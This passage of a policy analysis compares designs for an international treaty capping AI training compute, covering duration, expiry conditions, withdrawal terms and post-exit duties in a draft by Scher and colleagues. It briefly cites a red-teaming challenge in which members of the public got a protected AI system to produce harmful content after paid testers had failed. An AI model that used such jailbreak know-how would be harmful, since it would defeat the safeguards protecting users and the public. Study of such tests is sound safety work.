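| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
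| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke's ratings can be roughly compared by counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weighting the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. On this scoring, which Finke does not use, progress in preparedness gets 23 out of 30, an absence of incidents 21, and a fixed time limit 19, the same as having no condition. A date is easy to check and familiar to diplomats, but it has no connection with whether AI has become safer.

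The second-ranked option is easy to abuse. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious actors, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap in place could deliberately cause more. A period without incidents under the cap would also provide little evidence about models trained without it.

"Preparedness" covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It scores best because it is the most closely tied to the actual danger, but nobody has a reliable test for it. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the treaty. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by its answer.

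Narrower tests can also mislead. In a study Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its cap based on the first result would have raised it too soon.

Finke recommends starting the cap at once and writing the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what limits they needed. That convention imposed no binding cuts during the research stage,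 but Finke thinks AI moves too fast to wait.

The plan gives scientists time to learn from a working cap, and it gives governments a reason to take the work seriously. It is weakest at the fifth anniversary. Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions, which protects each of them from a standard it finds too lax or too strict. But a government tired of the cap could reject every proposal, refuse the extension and let the treaty lapse, without giving notice or citing extraordinary events. If computing power had kept growing, the other parties would then have much less time to react than at the start, as Gan's model showed. Finke mentions letting a designated group of signatories decide instead, but this would help only if the reluctant government was not in the group.

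### Unlimited duration with reviews

Scher and colleagues favor an agreement with no end date. They accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They expect the halt could last decades. If a shorter halt proves to be enough, governments can end it early, which is easier than reviving an expired treaty.

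The draft provides for change in three ways. The Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, can amend the treaty by consensus, with immediate effect. Other treaty members may suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. The treaty's technical body can revise definitions and methods more quickly, subject to the Council's veto. All members also meet to review the treaty every three years, instead of every five as under the NPT. Scher and colleagues say that even three years may be too long.

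A calculation from their own figures supports that doubt. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. The draft restricts research in order to stop this. If the restrictions failed completely, keeping models at the level that the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP first allowed would require a new cap of

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

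by the first review, and of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. The second figure is below the draft's threshold for monitoring training at all, which is 10²² FLOP. A treaty of unlimited duration could thus remain in force while its limits stopped working. Consensus makes the cap hard to weaken, but if tightening it needed an amendment, either the United States or China could block that as well.

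The draft's commentary suggests conditions under which the halt might end. One is that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) has a record of success over several years, with a consensus among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence. Others are strong controls on misuse and a single global AI project under international monitoring. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. However, the draft's articles would not oblige the Council to lift the halt once the world had met these conditions.

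### Does the draft have a plan for ending the halt?

Some critics of a treaty to halt AI development favour a rival approach, sometimes called "controlled takeoff", in which governments would take joint control of AI and let it advance slowly. More capable models could then help with safety research, and researchers could study the dangers directly. These critics argue that a halt that also restricts research would delay the discoveries needed to end it. They also worry about what might happen over several decades. In their war games, such treaties often broke down.

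Defenders of the draft answer that it already creates a body able to change the rules. That body could approve safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe, once developers could offer credible ones. Defenders argue that anything more specific would be guesswork, and that people who know more should decide later. Researchers who needed extra computing power for a safety experiment could ask for an exception.

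The critics reply that if the body starts approving new development, the world would return to the controlled takeoff they wanted, but would have lost years of research with better models. They agree that a halt might have to last decades but reject the claim that it must.

A detailed list of safety tests written now would probably be wrong, as the defenders argue, and Finke also leaves the details for later. But Finke assigns a named organisation to write the conditions by a set date. The draft by Scher and colleagues identifies who can end the halt but makes no one responsible for working out when. Negotiators could add such a duty and a deadline without adding an end date. How much the halt would slow safety research is a separate dispute that no wording on duration can settle.

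### Mixed designs

A treaty could combine the two approaches by renewing automatically every few years unless a majority of members object. A government that wanted to end the cap would then have to win votes openly. In a treaty between the United States and China, a majority means both, so the cap would continue until both agreed to drop it, much as Harstad recommends. In a treaty with forty members, however, twenty-one countries with hardly any chips could end the cap against the wishes of both powers. The founders could require the majority to include the United States and China, but smaller members might then see little point in voting.

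The Italian version, in which each government could leave at every renewal, suits AI less well. Departures would cluster on dates known years ahead, and members would build up their capacity before each date in case the others left.

The parties could also set a date for renegotiation but keep the cap in force until they replace it. This would remove the sudden end that makes preparation worthwhile. A treaty can change a great deal without expiring. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had no end date, and governments absorbed its rules into the World Trade Organization in 1994. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) argues that states also reopen investment treaties when they learn more about the legal and political consequences. A threat of expiry may therefore not be necessary to get them to renegotiate.

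The drawback is that a government that likes the existing terms can stall talks on revising them. If the cap froze an American lead, the United States would have little reason to revise it, and China could only threaten to withdraw. Drafters could make the cap change automatically if talks failed, but then a government that preferred the new cap would gain by stalling, whether it wanted a cap that tightened or one that loosened so it could train larger models.

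Expiry could also depend on safety conditions instead of a date. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely, so negotiators would have no model to copy. Requiring two approvals might guard against the obvious errors. The treaty's technical body would certify that the conditions had been met, and the members would then vote on raising the cap. A company could not get the cap raised just by passing a badly designed test, and governments could not raise it for commercial reasons over the technical body's objection.

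Raising the cap in steps would limit the harm from a mistake. If members allowed training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP and the resulting models proved dangerous, the members could return the cap to 10²⁴ for later runs. The models already trained would still exist, though, and someone might have copied them.

The conditions might also never be met, or one government might always find a reason to say that they had not been, so some governments would probably refuse to sign without a final date. A date five years away would bring back the race to prepare. With a date twenty-five years away, as with the NPT's conference, the race would start much later, but the date would do little to reassure a government that feared being trapped, and that government would care more about the withdrawal clause.

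## What should a state still owe after it leaves an AI agreement?

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* frees a state from "any obligation further to perform the treaty" once its withdrawal takes effect, but preserves rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while the treaty applied. If a member of an AI agreement secretly trains a model above the agreement's cap in May and its withdrawal takes effect on 1 June, it is still responsible for the May run, but it would not break the treaty by starting an identical run on 2 June.

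Withdrawal also releases the remaining members from their obligations to the former member, so they no longer have to admit its inspectors. A state that has left could remove monitoring equipment the next day, but a state that has only suspended the treaty might not be allowed to, because Article 72 requires it to refrain from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so drafters may add any duties the parties will accept. Investment treaties use this freedom the most.

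### Do long survival clauses keep states in?

The Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year survival clause is unusually long. *Energy Charter Treaty Reform*, by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that campaigns on the treaty, reports that 85 per cent of investment agreements with a survival clause set a shorter period, and that most set ten years or less. Italy left the treaty in 2016, and by 2021 it had faced at least seven claims under the clause, totalling more than $400 million.

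Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty despite remaining liable for twenty years, and other states have left too. Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notifications of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* records three further notices confirmed by Portugal, the depositary. Governments and campaigners still argue about clauses that extend liability after withdrawal. Asser Institute's *Ending ISDS to deliver the transition away from fossil fuels* (2026) announces a panel at November's UN climate conference on how states might end investors' right to bring claims against them.

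Long survival clauses may even encourage exit. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, studied 473 bilateral investment treaties, including 160 that one party had ended unilaterally. Wu found that unilateral termination was more likely when the survival clause was longer, by an average of about 2.25 per cent for each extra year.

Wu argues that governments use termination to bargain. When a host country ends a treaty, the partner country's existing investors keep their protection but its new investors get none, so the partner has a reason to negotiate a replacement. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, which started a ten-year survival period, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018.

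One step in this argument looks doubtful, because new investors lack protection until the governments sign another treaty, however long the old survival clause lasts. A simpler explanation might be that a long clause makes termination less alarming, since companies already in the country keep their protection for years. Wu also compares unilateral termination with other changes, such as replacing a treaty by mutual agreement, so the result is better evidence of how governments leave treaties than of whether they leave. The regressions use only about 200 observations, and the effect is only weakly significant in the version with the most controls.

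Drafters of an AI agreement therefore have little reason to expect that long-lasting duties after withdrawal will deter a government from leaving. The duties could still be worth having for what they secure once a state has left, but someone has to enforce them. An energy company can take Italy to arbitration and win damages. No company would have a similar reason to sue a state for training too large a model, so the agreement would have to name a body that could enforce the duties.

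### Taking back what membership provided

The NPT has no survival clause, and its standard inspection agreement lasts only while the state remains a party. The European and Japanese proposals of 2005 were meant to fill that gap. The European text, as quoted by Bunn and Timerbaev, would have continued inspections even at plants that a member had built itself, and would have frozen foreign-supplied equipment until it could be dismantled or sent back under the IAEA's control. Japan's version would have let suppliers demand that their goods be "neutralized" instead of returned.

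The 2005 conference adopted none of this. Resolution 1887 later encouraged suppliers to write return rights into their contracts, but such rights might have recovered little from North Korea. The Soviet Union trained North Korean engineers in the 1950s and supplied a research reactor with fuel in 1964, two decades before North Korea joined the NPT. Moscow could have asked for the reactor back, but it could not have undone the training, and North Korea went on to learn how to mine and refine its own uranium and to build its own reactors and a plutonium separation plant.

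A return clause suits AI chips better than reactors, because very few countries can make advanced chips and old chips wear out. But knowledge of how to train a model efficiently is as hard to take back as training in nuclear technology.

During the talks on the Paris Agreement, AILAC, a group of Latin American countries, proposed delaying a state's exit until its current commitment to cut emissions had expired and it had fulfilled all its duties under that commitment. The negotiating text let a withdrawal take effect one year after notice, and the final agreement kept that rule. The first American target was for 2025, so under AILAC's proposal the notice the United States gave in 2019 could not have taken effect until then. The wording might also have prevented a state that missed its target from leaving, since it would not have fulfilled its duties.

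This rule suits tasks that can be finished. If members of an AI agreement had promised to move their large chip clusters into monitored sites within two years, a state would have to complete the move before leaving. The rule does not suit a cap on training, which has no completion date, so a state would either never be free to leave or would wait no longer than usual.

### Article XV of the superintelligence draft

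The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require far more of a departing state than any of these models does. Its Article XV has four paragraphs, and the first only gives the agreement unlimited duration.

The second paragraph contains the supreme-interests clause and requires twelve months' notice. The state notifies the Coalition Technical Body, which would run inspections and set technical standards. Unlike the NPT, the paragraph does not require the state to describe the extraordinary events, or to notify the other parties or the Security Council directly.

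The third paragraph turns the notice period into a year of disarmament. The state must help the technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that, once outside, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI. In particular, it must remove two things from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable:

- every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s
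- "ASI-enabling assets", such as advanced chip-making equipment (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence)

Whatever it sends abroad must go into the control of someone the Executive Council approves.

Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to complete a training run at the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, if each sustained the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier. A state that complied could not compete in an AI race. It would also lose the chips that run ordinary AI services in its banks and hospitals.

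Read literally, the paragraph would restrict a former member's use of old models more than a current member's. The agreement is meant to preserve access to today's AI, and some of those models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Members could keep running it, but a departing state must be unable to deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds".

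Under the fourth paragraph, a former member remains subject to the draft's "Protective Actions" (Article XII). If there is credible evidence that any state is working towards superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. These are last resorts, so except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A member that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action.

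Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the dismantling duties "go beyond what we readily find" in earlier withdrawal clauses. They cite the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as precedent for the fourth paragraph. This precedent is weak because the Council was using powers it already had under the UN Charter, whereas Article XII lets a single state decide to strike.

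The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 applies to an armed attack, and a training run probably would not count as one. Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would no longer bind a state that had left.

The four paragraphs changed little from an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. The main difference is that the earlier version had a central international agency supervise the dismantling, while the later one involves the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Each would probably trust its own inspectors more than an agency's. But if the United States left, Chinese officials could oversee the removal of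 American data centres.

Scher and colleagues also mention optional hardware measures that would make leaving even harder: kill switches that let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

### Is this still a right to leave?

Article XV gives each state the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A state that withdrew would escape inspections and the ban on certain research, but it would give up its AI industry and its say in the rules. Other states could still attack it for breaking a limit it no longer accepted.

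Article XV also defeats the original purpose of the supreme-interests clause, which was to let members respond to a threat from outside the treaty. A government alarmed by an outsider's progress could not leave without surrendering the chips it needed to respond, so its only remedy would be to stay in and help stop the outsider.

Some countries would lose far more than others by leaving. A country with no large clusters would lose almost nothing, while one with 100,000 H100s would lose about $3.1 billion worth of chips at the draft's prices. The chip-makers could lose more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft, wants Taiwan and the Netherlands in the coalition because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan could hardly leave without dismantling its most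 important industry.

This is logical because the countries that would lose most are generally those that could do most damage outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe departing states as an "outsized risk" for that reason, and their commentary openly states that a state that leaves will "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". They believe that any superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. If so, no state should be free to leave and build one. A government that thinks the danger is smaller, or that it could manage it, would see these terms as a trap.

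### Would the great powers sign?

Critics of the draft have pointed out that a superpower would be giving up power it might never get back. They note that the Soviet Union refused a comparable bargain after the Second World War, when the United States offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control. They also consider the withdrawal terms underdeveloped.

Article XV does not say whether an Executive Council member keeps its vote after giving notice, which both the United States and China would want to know. Because the Council works by consensus, a departing United States that kept its vote could refuse to approve any destination for its chips. Without a vote, it would have to accept China's choice or destroy the chips.

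Aaron Scher has conceded much of the criticism. Citing a lack of expertise, Scher expressed little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate heavily over them. Scher's main defence is that the terms are meant for a world in which at least some leaders are already very worried about superintelligence and members are keeping AI chips away from everyone else. A government could join and get chips to run existing models, or stay out and risk having neither chips nor security from attack. Governments would then find it unattractive to stay out or withdraw, whatever Article XV required.

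In the MIRI team's version of the offer, members would share access to the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and bar outsiders from buying chips or chip-making equipment. The chips outsiders already had would gradually fail or become obsolete.

This is a good argument for why Brazil or Indonesia might join and stay, but it is much weaker for the two countries whose exit matters most. American companies design most AI chips, so by leaving, the United States would give up access to something it largely controls. China depends more on foreign suppliers, but it is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain, though the MIRI team says its progress is slow. If China succeeded ten years into a halt, the offer of chips would no longer give it a reason to stay.

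Scher and colleagues expect a former member that wanted to avoid Protective Actions to negotiate separately with the states concerned. If the threatened strikes would be unlawful, any deal reached that way might be void, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty if a state's consent was obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter.

### A government that refuses to dismantle

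A government that leaves the agreement to build a forbidden model will not hand over its chips first. North Korea offered no inspections during its 1993 notice period. Scher and colleagues accept that later sanctions failed to stop its weapons programme, and they call barriers to withdrawal "challenging" in practice.

As examples of protective action, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Both countries were parties to the NPT when they were attacked. North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been bombed. A government comparing the three countries could draw the wrong lesson, that it should get the forbidden capability quickly.

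A duty to dismantle could still be useful against such a government, because refusal would be visible. If it turned away inspectors who came to collect the first chips, the other members would know within weeks that it was refusing to comply. But the draft sets no timetable within the year, so a state could delay this warning by keeping every chip until the last month without breaking the rule.

Drafters could fix that with quarterly targets. Suppose a state with 100,000 chips had to disable 25,000 of them every three months. The time it would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would rise as the year went on:

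| Months after notice | Chips left | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 3 | 75,000 | 39 days |
| 6 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 9 | 25,000 | 116 days |
| 12 | None in large clusters | No practical route |

Here, a state that complies has less hardware over time, so waiting takes it further from breakout, unlike a follower in Gan's model, which gets closer because it keeps adding chips. The danger is greatest in the first quarter, when a state that changed its mind about complying would still have most of its hardware.

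Article XV's duty is so harsh that a government wanting to train a larger model has no reason to give notice of withdrawal. Leaving would never make the training lawful, whereas an ordinary clause would allow it after a waiting period. The government would do better to prepare in secret, or to stay a member in name and stop cooperating. Helfer's warning that very difficult exits lead to cheating seems to apply fully here.

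### Milder duties

Continued inspection would be a much lighter obligation for a departing state. It could keep its chips and train whatever it liked, but the other states could monitor it for a fixed period. Two years would probably cover its first large training run, even if it had to build a gigawatt data centre first. Inspectors could estimate roughly how large a model the state was training by counting chips and measuring how long the clusters ran, without seeing any code.

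A former member that still accepts inspections might reasonably ask to inspect the remaining members in return. If they refused, it would be giving its rivals information without receiving any, and would have a good excuse to shut the inspectors out. A mutual arrangement would be easier to sustain. Governments could put it in a separate inspection treaty with a longer notice period than the treaty that sets the cap, so that leaving the cap did not end the inspections.

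Inspection does not stop a former member from training a dangerous model, however. If inspectors reported such training in the second month, the other members would still have to decide what to do about it. Inspection would be an easy way for a government that left because it feared an outsider to reassure its old partners, but a government that left to get ahead of them would want inspections to end.

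A duty to return shared technology would work best if members never fully handed it over. The coalition could lease chips to smaller countries instead of selling them, or give those countries access to clusters abroad. It could then end either arrangement on the day a state left, and no inspector would have to search for anything. But the United States and China would mostly own their chips, so the duty would hardly affect either country.

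A ban on using models obtained through membership would be far harder to enforce, because someone can copy a model file in secret, and a former member could also use the model's outputs to train a new one. Sharing less in the first place is better protection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members get no access to one another's models unless the owner grants it.

The draft allows much more sharing of information about data centres. Its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. If either country left, it would keep a detailed record of where the other's chips were and how they were guarded, which would be very useful for planning sabotage. Article XV does not require a former member to keep this information secret, and Article 70 of the Vienna Convention might release it from the confidentiality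 rules it had accepted. A survival clause for secrecy would close this legal gap. The former member would still have the information, though it would become less useful as the others moved or replaced their chips.

People who reported violations also need protection after a state leaves. The draft forbids members to punish whistleblowers, but a state that left would no longer owe that duty, even to citizens who had exposed the programme it was leaving to pursue. An engineer who heard rumours of a withdrawal might therefore stay silent just when a report would be most valuable. The Rome Statute preserves a state's duty to cooperate with investigations that were under way before it left, and an AI agreement could likewise keep protecting anyone who made a report before the exit took effect. A vengeful government might ignore the rule, so the remaining members' duty to offer asylum would probably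 protect an informant better.
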